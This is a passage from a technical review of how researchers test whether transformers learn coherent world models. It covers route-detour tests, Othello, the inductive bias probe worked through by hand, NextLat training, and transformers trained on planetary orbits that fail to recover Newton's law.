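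The random-walk model performed far better, although only 51% of its routes survived at the 75% rate when the replacement was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. Beckmann and colleagues found that individual forced turns did not particularly harm this model, but repeated forcing did because it left the car far from its destination late in the ride.

Vafa and colleagues take the detour results as support for their metrics, since the model trained on random walks did best on both. However, random walks often turn away from the destination, so a forced detour looks much more like that model's training data than the other models'. The choice of training routes could have improved the detour score and the metric scores separately.

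### Othello and seating puzzles

The same pattern appeared in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two models scored almost the same on the older measures. But the championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

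They also gave eight language models of that time, including GPT-4, puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. Two different lists of statements can leave the same arrangements possible, and a coherent solver should allow the same further statements after both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the best compression score, 0.53. The researchers had to get these judgements by prompting instead of reading off probabilities, so a failure may come from a mistake in one answer or from losing track of the state.

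### Training a model to predict its own next state

If ordinary training leaves a model with poor compression, changing the training might help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a transformer can look back at any earlier token (here, any earlier turn), so nothing pushes it to gather the history into one compact summary. A network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory has to make such a summary.

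Their method, NextLat, adds that pressure during training. Let hₜ be the network's *hidden state* after t tokens, meaning the activity in its final layer just before it predicts the next token xₜ₊₁. A small second network p tries to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the next token:

ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus a penalty for the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and the actual hₜ₊₁. Another penalty applies when the two imply different probabilities for the token after that. After training, the transformer can generate routes without the second network.

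Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction become perfect, the hidden state hₜ is a *belief state*, a summary that is as good as the entire history for predicting the future. hₜ gives the probabilities for the next token, and that token and hₜ together give hₜ₊₁. The same two steps then repeat from hₜ₊₁ until the end of the sequence.

The theorem guarantees that the hidden state keeps the information that matters, but not that it discards the rest. A hidden state that stored the complete history would also satisfy both conditions. In the walker example, the theorem rules out merging positions 2 and 3, but it doesn't require the model to compress by treating "R" and "R S" alike. Any pressure to compress has to come from practical limits, such as the fixed size of hₜ and the small network that must predict it.

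The experiment on the Manhattan random walks compared the method with three alternatives: ordinary next-token training; multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several later tokens at once; and joint multi-token prediction, which predicts later tokens while taking the ones in between into account. The table also gives the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions that the hidden states use.

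| Training method | Compression | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87% | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95% | 52.7 |

NextLat has the best compression score, but it should be compared with the 0.65 in the first row rather than the 0.50 from 2024, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, used a network with a different shape, and tested only pairs of places within 50 moves of each other. Based on what Beckmann and colleagues found about distant destinations, the last change alone would probably raise the score.

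### Did better compression go with better detours?

In these four models, compression was only loosely related to performance under detours. Multi-token prediction matched NextLat under detours, although its compression was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. Joint multi-token prediction had by far the worst compression but still did a little better under detours than ordinary training. Effective rank fits the detour results more closely, since the two low-rank models both reached 95%, but four models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

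In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the shortest-path data to compare five models that differed only in their training objective. The model with ordinary training had a compression score of 0.108, and 69.2% of its routes were valid with detours at 1% of turns. The best variant, which ties multi-token predictions to the network's own later hidden states, reached 0.143 and 73.3%. The three models in between ranked in almost the same order on both measures. The gains are small, about twice their standard errors, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

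Beckmann and colleagues also scored two random-walk models of equal size, one with ordinary training and one with NextLat. The ordinary model had a compression of 0.523 and reached the destination under the harshest detours 77.5% of the time, compared with 0.556 and 78.5% for the NextLat model. With a thousand test rides per model, a gap of one percentage point would be well within chance. The much larger random-walk model from 2024 had a compression of 0.524, almost the same as the smaller ordinary model, but reached the destination under those detours only 63.1% of the time, 14 points less often.

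Compression and detour success are still somewhat connected. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the large model's internal signal for its current intersection, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and detour success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Errors in tracking position evidently lower both scores, but each also depends on other things, such as the distance to the destination and how much the detours resemble the training routes.

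## How can a model's learning from a few labels be tested?

A continuation test needs a world in which some sequences are illegal, so it can't be used on planetary motion. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues works in both kinds of world, because it tests how a model extends a few made-up labels to other inputs. Newton's law similarly earned its reputation by answering questions that had played no part in its discovery.

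### The procedure

Anyone who can fine-tune the model and knows the state behind each input can run the probe in five steps:

1. Postulate a state map φ, such as the one from the walker's moves to its position.
2. Flip a coin for each state and give every history that leads to that state the resulting label, 0 or 1. Sample 100 histories with their labels. This is one dataset.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the dataset. A copy that had already learned one labeling would carry it over into the next.
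4. Let the fine-tuned copy label a set of held-out histories.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies, always with the same held-out histories, and compare the answers in pairs.

For the walker, Vafa and colleagues took 1,000 random walks of 100 moves and cut each one off after every move, which gave 100,000 histories. They sampled 2,000 of these for the comparison, enough for almost two million pairs. They also ran the procedure on untrained networks of the same design, because a network's design alone may favour some labelings over others. The difference between the two runs is what pretraining contributed.

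Let f_D(x) be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset D gives to history x, and let X and X′ be two held-out histories drawn at random. The two scores are

R-IB = P( f_D(X) = f_D(X′), given that φ(X) = φ(X′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( f_D(X) = f_D(X′), given that φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ),

averaged over all the datasets. R-IB is the share of same-state pairs that get the same label, so splitting errors lower it. D-IB is the share of different-state pairs that get different labels, so merging errors lower it.

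Neither formula contains the correct label, so the probe measures only which inputs the model groups together. A model that had learned every labeling reversed, with a 0 wherever the coin gave a 1, would get the same scores as one that had learned it correctly.

### Four predictors on the line

Four held-out histories are enough to work out the scores by hand. "R" and "R S" end at position 2, and "R R" and "R R S" end at position 3, so two of the six possible pairs share a position.

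An *oracle* is a comparison learner that receives the true state and extrapolates from it. Here it only has to remember one label per position, and 100 examples will almost always include all five positions. Its predictions therefore always match for two histories that share a position. For two histories at different positions, they match half the time, because each label is a coin flip. Its D-IB is only 0.5, and no learner that predicts the labels correctly could do better on average.

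A constant predictor, which answers 0 to everything, has a perfect R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.

Suppose a learner using the last-move heuristic collects all the training histories that end in the same move as the new one and answers with their majority label, flipping a coin if there is a tie. In a long walk, histories ending in R finish equally often at positions 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those ending in S finish equally often at all five positions. With plenty of examples, the answer after R is the majority label of positions 2 to 5, and the answer after S is the majority label of all five. The two answers can differ only when the labels of positions 2 to 5 are tied, which happens in 6 of 16 labelings, and then they differ half the time. So the learner gives different answers after R and after S in 3/16 of the datasets.

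Both same-position pairs contain one history ending in R and one ending in S, so they agree 13/16 of the time. Of the four different-position pairs, two share a last move and always agree, and the other two agree 13/16 of the time, so the average is 29/32.

| Predictor | Raw R-IB | Raw D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
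| Last-move heuristic | 13/16 | 3/32 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin for every history | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The raw columns are awkward to read because the oracle and the coin-flipper have the same D-IB, and because a raw R-IB of 1/2 is worth nothing. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores. In their results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. (A sentence in their appendix has the two ends the other way round, which makes no sense of the published numbers.) The simplest rescaling that fits this description is

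rescaled R-IB = 2 × raw R-IB − 1

rescaled D-IB = 2 × raw D-IB,

and the last two columns use it.

Random answers give an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1, while constant answers give the reverse. More generally, if a model's answers have nothing to do with the state, any two inputs agree at some rate a whether or not they share a state. The model's rescaled scores are then 2a − 1 for R-IB and 2 − 2a for D-IB, which always add up to 1. An R-IB of 0.7 with a D-IB of 0.3 is therefore no evidence that the model bases its answers on the state. Vafa and colleagues summarise the two scores with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which equals 1 for a model whose answers are unrelated to the state.

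The last-move heuristic totals less than 1 in the table only because the four histories were chosen so that no two leading to the same position end in the same move. For pairs drawn at random from long walks, the same calculation gives an R-IB of 0.73 and a D-IB of 0.29. These add up to 1.02, almost exactly what a model that ignored the position would get.

### When the answers are numbers

Two planets practically never share a state exactly, so sorting pairs into "same" and "different" is no use for orbits. The general version of the probe replaces agreement with *extrapolative predictability*, which measures how well one could guess the model's answer to one input from its answer to another:

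I(x, x′) = − min over h in H of E_D[ ℓ( h(f_D(x)), f_D(x′) ) ].

Here ℓ is a loss, such as the squared difference, and E_D is the average over datasets. H is the set of functions that the tester allows for predicting one answer from the other. Because of the minus sign, a higher value means that the answer is more predictable.

The choice of H affects what counts as similar. Suppose each dataset labels position p with a(p − 3), where a is a random number. Positions 2 and 4 then have the labels −a and a. If H includes the function that flips a number's sign, each label predicts the other perfectly, even though the two positions are different states. In the orbit test, H contains only the identity function, which leaves a number unchanged, so two answers predict each other only to the extent that they are close.

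The oracle needs a rule for extending labels to states it has not seen. The tester picks a set G of admissible functions of the state, such as all linear functions, and the oracle uses the one that fits the labels best:

f*_D(x) = g_D(φ(x)), where g_D is the g in G that minimises the sum of ℓ( g(φ(x)), y ) over the examples (x, y) in D.

Writing I* for the oracle's extrapolative predictability, the inductive bias toward the world model between two levels s₁ and s₂ is

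IB(s₁, s₂) = E[ I(X, X′), given that s₁ ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ s₂ ].

The tester gathers all the pairs that are about equally similar under the oracle and checks how similar they are under the model. The binary scores are the special case in which a pair either agrees or does not and G contains every function of the state.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues again used 100 datasets of 100 examples. Each example is one labelled moment from a different trajectory. The state at that moment is a list of six numbers, and the label is a weighted sum of them. To choose the weights for each dataset, they drew 50 sets at random and kept the one whose sums best preserved the order of the distances between states, so that similar states tended to get similar labels. They then sampled 2,000 held-out inputs and computed the distance between the oracle's predictions for each pair. They sorted the pairs by this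 distance into 20 bins of equal width and averaged the distance between the model's predictions in each bin. On a plot of the model's distance against the oracle's, a model that extrapolates like the oracle lies on the 45-degree line.

The walker example can again be checked by hand. Suppose the label is the position itself and G is the set of linear functions. The oracle then outputs the position. A last-move learner that predicts the average label of the matching training histories outputs 3.5 after any R (the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5) and 3 after any S.

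| Pair of histories | Positions | Oracle's distance | Last-move learner's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, R S | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R, R R | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R, R R R R | 2 and 5 | 3 | 0 |

The learner's distance is above the diagonal when the oracle's distance is 0 and far below it when the oracle's distance is large. A constant predictor gives a flat line at zero. The orbit model's plotted results are also far from the diagonal.

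### Choices that change the score

The tester has to specify the state map before starting, and the scores depend on that choice. If the tester had proposed that the state was the last move, the last-move learner would have scored a perfect 1 on both measures. A low score is therefore evidence against the proposed state, but it doesn't show which other state the model uses. Vafa and colleagues list this as a limitation, because an analyst must guess what a model has learned before testing for it.

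The distribution of labels matters most when there are many states. If labels are assigned by coin flip, the label of one state gives no information about the label of another. This isn't a problem on a line of five positions, because the examples cover them all. In Othello, the 100 examples may leave many boards unlabelled. Suppose a model identifies every board correctly but gives each unlabelled board the label of its closest labelled neighbour. Its D-IB would fall even though it never mistook one board for another. To score 1, it would have to label each new board at random, independently of the others.

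With numerical labels, a similar problem arises from the set G. If a walker's labels are 10, 20 and 30 at positions 1, 2 and 3, a linear oracle predicts 50 at position 5, while an oracle that copies the nearest labelled position predicts 30. Both use the true state, but their predictions for positions 3 and 5 differ by 20 for the linear oracle and 0 for the other, so a model could match one oracle but not the other. In the orbit test, Vafa and colleagues tried both a linear oracle and a neural network with two layers of five units, and found similar results.

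In the main version of the orbit test, the model had to extrapolate to solar systems for which it had seen no labels. In an easier version, it received labels for two moments of each trajectory and had to fill in the rest, so it did not need to work out the masses for an entirely new system. The model did poorly in this version too.

### Othello and reordered moves

The choice of inputs needed more care in Othello. Two randomly drawn games that reach the same board almost certainly consist of the same moves in a different order, so a model that only checked whether two lists contain the same moves would seem to know the board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues generated all legal openings of ten moves and picked a board that many of them reach. They then used every legal ordering of the moves that lead to it. Because players flip each other's disks, the order of moves can change the board,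 so a model that ignores order cannot tell these openings apart.

The resulting set has 210 openings, but the researchers count 2,100 inputs because each opening also supplies its first move, its first two moves, and so on. The precaution works only for inputs of equal length that contain the same moves. Inputs of different lengths always leave different numbers of disks on the board, and about 90% of pairs drawn uniformly from all 2,100 inputs differ in length.

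A learner could simply count the moves and answer with the majority label for that count. Inputs that share a board have the same count, so its R-IB would be 1. Boards with different numbers of disks get their labels from independent coin flips, so its answers for different counts would match half the time, just like the oracle's. With the simple rescaling, its D-IB would be at least 0.90, so it would score close to perfect even though it uses only the number of disks on the board. Comparing only inputs of the same length would fix this flaw in the test.

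### How much fine-tuning?

Vafa and colleagues repeated the Othello probe with different numbers of examples and training steps. The table shows the results for each number of examples after 100 steps, for the transformer and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one move at a time and carries a memory from each move to the next.

| Examples per dataset | Transformer R-IB | Transformer D-IB | LSTM R-IB | LSTM D-IB |
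|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The other three types of network followed the same pattern between 10 and 500 examples. With few labels, they gave many inputs the same answer, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. This may be partly due to chance, since ten coin flips split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and a network that has learned little else can favour the more common label. With 500 labels, the networks separated more boards, but they also separated more histories that led to the same board. The transformer's total rose from 1.23 to 1.43, so the extra labels helped it follow the board. That gain is small compared with the change in either score alone, and someone who reported only R-IB would conclude that more labels made the model worse.

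R-IB fell for all five types of network between 10 and 50 training steps, and after that only the simplest recurrent network changed much. The networks' ranking also changed with the number of steps. The LSTM had the highest R-IB of the five after 10 steps (0.81) and the lowest after 100 (0.56). A comparison at a single number of steps can therefore reflect how quickly each network learns new labels as much as what it learned in pretraining.

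The recipe for fine-tuning has other ingredients that testers rarely report on. A network that has been predicting moves needs a new output layer to produce labels, and somebody has to choose how large that layer's starting weights are. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out what this choice does in diagonal linear networks. These are very simple networks in which each input feature has its own weights in two layers and no feature mixes with another. When several solutions fit the fine-tuning labels, training ends at the one with the lowest total cost, and each feature has its own price. The price of giving a feature the weight z falls as a quantity k rises, where

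√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here β is the weight that the feature had after pretraining, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, λ describes how that size was divided between the two layers, and γ is the size of the new output weights. Only β depends on pretraining. If γ is large, γ² is much larger than the other term, and all features are penalized nearly equally.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that c = 0.001 and λ = 0, and that pretraining used one feature (β = 1) but not another (β = 0). When γ is 0, the formula of Anguita and colleagues makes the penalty for a weight of 1 on the unused feature about 13 times the penalty for the same weight on the used one. The ratio falls to 2.6 when γ is 1 and to 1.02 when γ is 10, although the pretrained network and the labels are the same in all three cases. If the used feature were the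 walker's position and the unused one the last move, a tester with γ = 0 would find a strong bias toward the position, and a tester with γ = 10 would find almost none.

Transformers are far more complicated than this, and the theory assumes that fine-tuning continues until the model fits every label, whereas the probe stops after a fixed number of steps. But Anguita and colleagues found that the same starting choices affected generalisation in image classifiers and in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. It seems safest to treat a probe score as a property of the model and its fine-tuning recipe together, and to try several recipes before attributing a poor score to the model.

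An earlier experiment suggests that the number of labels a model needs can also show how strongly it leans toward a feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences in its ambiguous tasks with ones that fitted only the grammatical feature. If two models both start out following the superficial feature, the one that switches after fewer such sentences has the stronger leaning toward grammar. Models trained on only a few million words could already represent the grammatical features, but they needed far more data to prefer them. A version of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on about 30 billion words needed few or none of the replacement sentences.

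For the walker, a tester could likewise start with labels that fit both the position and the last move, then add a few that fit only the position. The ordinary probe doesn't start with labels that fit both, because its labels are coin flips and usually contradict the last-move rule. Unlike the method with mixed sentences, however, it does not require the tester to know the heuristic in advance.

### Compared with a continuation test

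The probe can test a model even in a world that has no illegal sequences, as the orbits show. It also tests whether the model uses the state when it learns a new task, which the continuation test does not. A transformer might track the walker's position well enough to accept exactly the right continuations, yet learn new labels more readily from the last move than from the position. It would then pass the continuation test and fail the probe. The continuation test is more relevant to someone who wants a reliable route planner, and the probe is more relevant to a scientist who hopes to adapt a model of orbits to predict forces.

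Getting this extra information requires a lot of computing. Testing five types of network, each with and without pretraining, on 100 datasets takes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for a single world. A continuation test needs none of these runs, and its results cannot depend on an output layer that the tester added.

The probe also requires fine-tuning the model, which outsiders often cannot do. Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the three commercial language models they wanted to test on orbits. Instead, their prompts gave the true force at 10 of the 450 moments in each trajectory, and the models filled in the rest. This test is smaller and different, because it covers one task rather than many random ones. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash generalised very differently from its prompt than from fine-tuning, so the two tests may give different results.

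## What did the tests find in models trained on planetary orbits?

Vafa and colleagues gave a network only a record of planets' positions, which is what Kepler started with. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. The orbits had semimajor axes from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun). The simulated planets do not pull on one another, because their masses are tiny next to the star's, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. The researchers computed the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. The data therefore lack the departures from ellipses that gave astronomers evidence for Newton's law.

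A transformer reads tokens from a fixed list, so the researchers divided each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and recorded which bin each body was in. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide, or 2 million kilometres. Each sequence has 1,000 positions, taken either every week or every six months, with a marker at the start showing which. Each position has two coordinates, and the full dataset has 20 billion tokens. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) for 25 passes through the data.

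The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A high score is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. The published errors imply that repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, if the comparison is with always guessing the average position on the orbit. The transformer's squared error is a better sign of its skill, as it was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead than that of repeating the last position. The error was still about 1,000 times smaller when the transformer continued an orbit for 100 steps from its own predictions.

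In the inductive bias probe, however, the transformer, after fine-tuning on simple functions of the state, gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states. These are the numerical counterparts of merging and splitting errors.

Vafa and colleagues got nearly identical results when they trained another transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with both masses drawn from the same range (0.0001 to 0.01 solar masses) and positions measured from their common centre of mass. The results also stayed poor in the easier version of the probe. They ran this test because a star that outweighs its planets a thousandfold hardly moves, which might have explained the earlier poor results.

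### What law did the predicted forces follow?

Force is a simple function of the state, so a model that extrapolates from the state should need few examples to predict it. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the observations, or at most about ten per planet. It predicted the force vectors at the remaining moments poorly. The oracle in this test predicted them well by averaging the forces at the two labelled moments whose states were closest to the state at the moment being predicted.

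In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems. They added two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems, then kept only the 5,000 test moments whose states most resembled labelled ones. To find the law behind the predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula. The program takes the data and a list of building blocks (here addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses) and looks for a short combination that fits. Newton's law is simple enough for the program to find, since m₁m₂/r² needs only multiplication and an inverse.

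The researchers ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, which they called galaxies. With r for the distance and m₁ and m₂ for the masses, it returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

| Sample | Formula for the transformer's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
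| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. In the formula for sample 4, the force rises and falls about once every 6.3 AU as a planet moves away from its star. The transformer trained on two-body systems produced the formula m₁/exp(r), in which the force falls with distance, but far too fast. Going from 10 to 20 AU should make the force 4 times weaker, but this formula makes it 22,000 times weaker. When the researchers applied the same search to the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

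The experiment doesn't fully support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same pool of test moments and the same fine-tuned transformer, so they differed only by chance. A trained network is a single fixed function, so if two random samples of its answers yield unrelated formulas, the most likely reason is that no short formula fits the answers well. The oracle's success shows that the search works on accurate predictions, but there was no comparison with forces that follow Newton's law plus some random error. That comparison would show how much error makes the search return nonsense.

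The wide range of force strengths may also have hurt the transformer. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, the stars' by 10 and the squared distances by almost 20,000, so the strongest force can be about two billion times the weakest. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, which depends almost entirely on the strong forces. A 1% error on one force adds 100 times as much to the squared error as predicting zero for a force a thousand times weaker. The oracle handled the same forces, but it only looked up similar states and did not minimise an error.

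### Three language models from 2025

Vafa and colleagues used prompts to test three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to fill in the missing forces for five simulated planets. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force.

Someone who guessed that the outcomes were forces could fill in a whole trajectory from one value, because the masses stay the same throughout and only the distance changes. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Its squared distance from the sun is then 728.3. At the last moment the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66), with a squared distance of 656.5, so the outcome should be

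2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them. Vafa (2025) noted that these models had explicitly been trained on Newton's laws, so the failure cannot come from a lack of exposure to the formula. They may have failed to identify it as relevant, or they may have made mistakes in producing 450 numbers in a single answer. The formulas it found were simpler than those for the orbit transformer, but five systems contain only five combinations of masses, too few to determine how a force depends on mass.

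The three models were among the best of mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer tests of language models on physical laws mostly pose a different problem. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model is told to find and state the unfamiliar laws of simulated worlds, and it plans its own experiments. In one example, after 16 rounds of experiments in a world with gravity, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that the attraction weakens as 1/r, as gravity would in two dimensions, instead of 1/r². The 2025 test measured whether a model would apply a familiar law to numbers that nobody had identified as forces. A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the other.

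### A distorted map of space

Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network by Lemos and colleagues that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but it had Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much less could be built in for a network to still recover the law. They began by examining the trained transformer that Vafa's group had released.

A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, called the bin's *embedding*, so training has to bring the embeddings of neighbouring bins together. Liu and colleagues searched the embeddings for a direction along which the bins line up in the right order and spacing. The best direction had an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. If all 7,000 bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit as the embeddings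 represent it, the circle became four blurred clouds, one for each quadrant.

The poor map may explain a good part of the failure on forces. If the network represents two neighbouring positions as unrelated, a force label at one carries little information about the other, whatever the network has learned about motion. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" for world models, arguing that a network cannot work out the force without the distance. That seems too strong, because the transformer continues orbits very precisely and so must keep track of positions somehow. The search covered only the embeddings, the first step of the computation, and only straight directions within them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a more complicated form.

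They studied the effect of the bins on a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line. With V bins and an amount D of training data, the map's shortfall from a perfect score was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed markedly as the data grew toward 100 million tokens. Cutting the number to 128 helped greatly, but coarser bins also make predictions less precise.

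Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, because nearby positions are then nearby inputs. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to accumulating errors. A network that continues an orbit from its own output soon works from slightly wrong positions, which it never saw in training, and in their tests the predicted planet often ended up in the sun or far out in space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With a well-chosen amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried. Without noise, bins could still work better when there was a lot of data, as in the original experiment.

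### Ellipses or forces?

Once they had dealt with the map, Liu and colleagues could study what a network learns about the motion itself. They used a simplified set of orbits with one planet, one time step and a star of constant mass. Then they varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use.

A context of two is a natural choice because of how Newton's laws work over a short time step Δt. If rₙ is the planet's position at step n, measured from the star, the next position is approximately

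rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ − GM Δt² rₙ/|rₙ|³,

where M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the star. No earlier positions appear. Someone who can see the whole path has another option, which is to fit an ellipse and follow it round.

Linear probes read properties of the force and of the orbital ellipse from the networks' internal activity. The force targets were its strength and two components. The ellipse targets were the two axes and a vector that points along the long axis and gives the eccentricity (how elongated the orbit is).

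| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At context lengths in between, the networks shifted steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. These labels are a matter of degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that much of the other description can also be read from the network. Liu and colleagues say the Keplerian networks make better long forecasts because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

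The formula above also makes the force result less surprising. The bending term is the only part of the next position that is not a simple sum of the two inputs. A network that receives only two positions and predicts the next one well therefore has to compute something very close to the acceleration, which here equals the force on a planet of unit mass.

A context of two positions was enough here because the star's mass was fixed. In the original data, stars differ in mass, and the same two positions and time step lead to a more sharply bent path around a heavier star. It takes at least three positions to determine how much the path bends, and so to predict the next one. A network with a context of two would have failed on the original task even if its computations were Newtonian.

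Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on any of their networks or fine-tune them to predict forces, so their results don't show that a shorter context would have let the transformer that failed the probe pass it. They speculate that a network that computes forces would also predict unfamiliar motion correctly.

### Training with some physics added

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested both forecasts and force learning, and kept the 7,000 bins. Their transformers were the same size as the original but were trained on only 100,000 systems, each with a single planet. In the tests, they gave a network 32 observed moments and had it generate the next 128.

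One change was to train the network to output the planet's *angular momentum* as well as its next position. With μ for a mass that combines those of planet and star, r for the position relative to the star and v for the relative velocity, the angular momentum is

L = μ(r_x v_y − r_y v_x).

Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's rule of equal areas. The rule holds for any force that points at the star, regardless of how the force's strength varies with distance, so this training does not directly hint at an inverse-square law. The model does not use the extra output to generate its forecast.

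Over three training runs, adding angular momentum as an extra output reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², but most of the difference comes from one bad run of the ordinary network. When Christou and colleagues extended the comparison to five runs, the extra output helped in all five, but the median error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13 AU². They also tried a similar quantity that is not constant along the orbit. Angular momentum reduced the error more than this quantity in only three of five runs, so it is not clear that conservation was what helped.

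Another change, *pairwise geometry*, built some symmetry into the network. A small added component estimates where two bodies will move next from their distance and relative motion. Rotating the whole system rotates the estimate with it. Adding the component reduced the error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU², compared with a network that also predicted movements relative to the star but lacked the component. A third technique, which Christou and colleagues call TDV, trains the network so that its internal state for a planet changes predictably with the planet's movement, much as NextLat does for routes.

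### Learning forces from 25 labels

Christou and colleagues then gave each network a new output layer and fine-tuned it to predict forces, using 25 labels per orbit and 424 more for testing. The 16 orbits came from eight planets, each observed at two time intervals. The score in the table is the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The last two columns give each fine-tuned network's score, without further training, on orbits with an eccentricity of 0.45 and on orbits around a star of twice the mass.

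| Network | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction | Eccentricity 0.45 | Double stellar mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.08 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary, with angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary, with forces in pretraining | 4.88 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Relative positions, with TDV | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
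| Pairwise geometry | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The force always points from the planet to the star, and the network receives both positions, so a perfect score requires neither the masses nor the inverse-square law. Yet the best network reached only 0.54, which corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. Even a low positive score can be misleading. On one orbit, Christou and colleagues replaced the predictions of some force-trained networks with an arrow that always pointed the same way. The arrow scored 0.39, slightly higher than the actual predictions, which scored 0.37.

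The column for double stellar mass has a similar weakness, which Christou and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling the star's mass doubles the force without changing its direction, so the score doesn't measure whether a network has learned how force depends on mass. The test was also harder than it looks, because its stars had one or two solar masses, while those in pretraining had at most about 1% of the Sun's mass. A low score could therefore come from the new question, from conditions far outside the training range, or from both.

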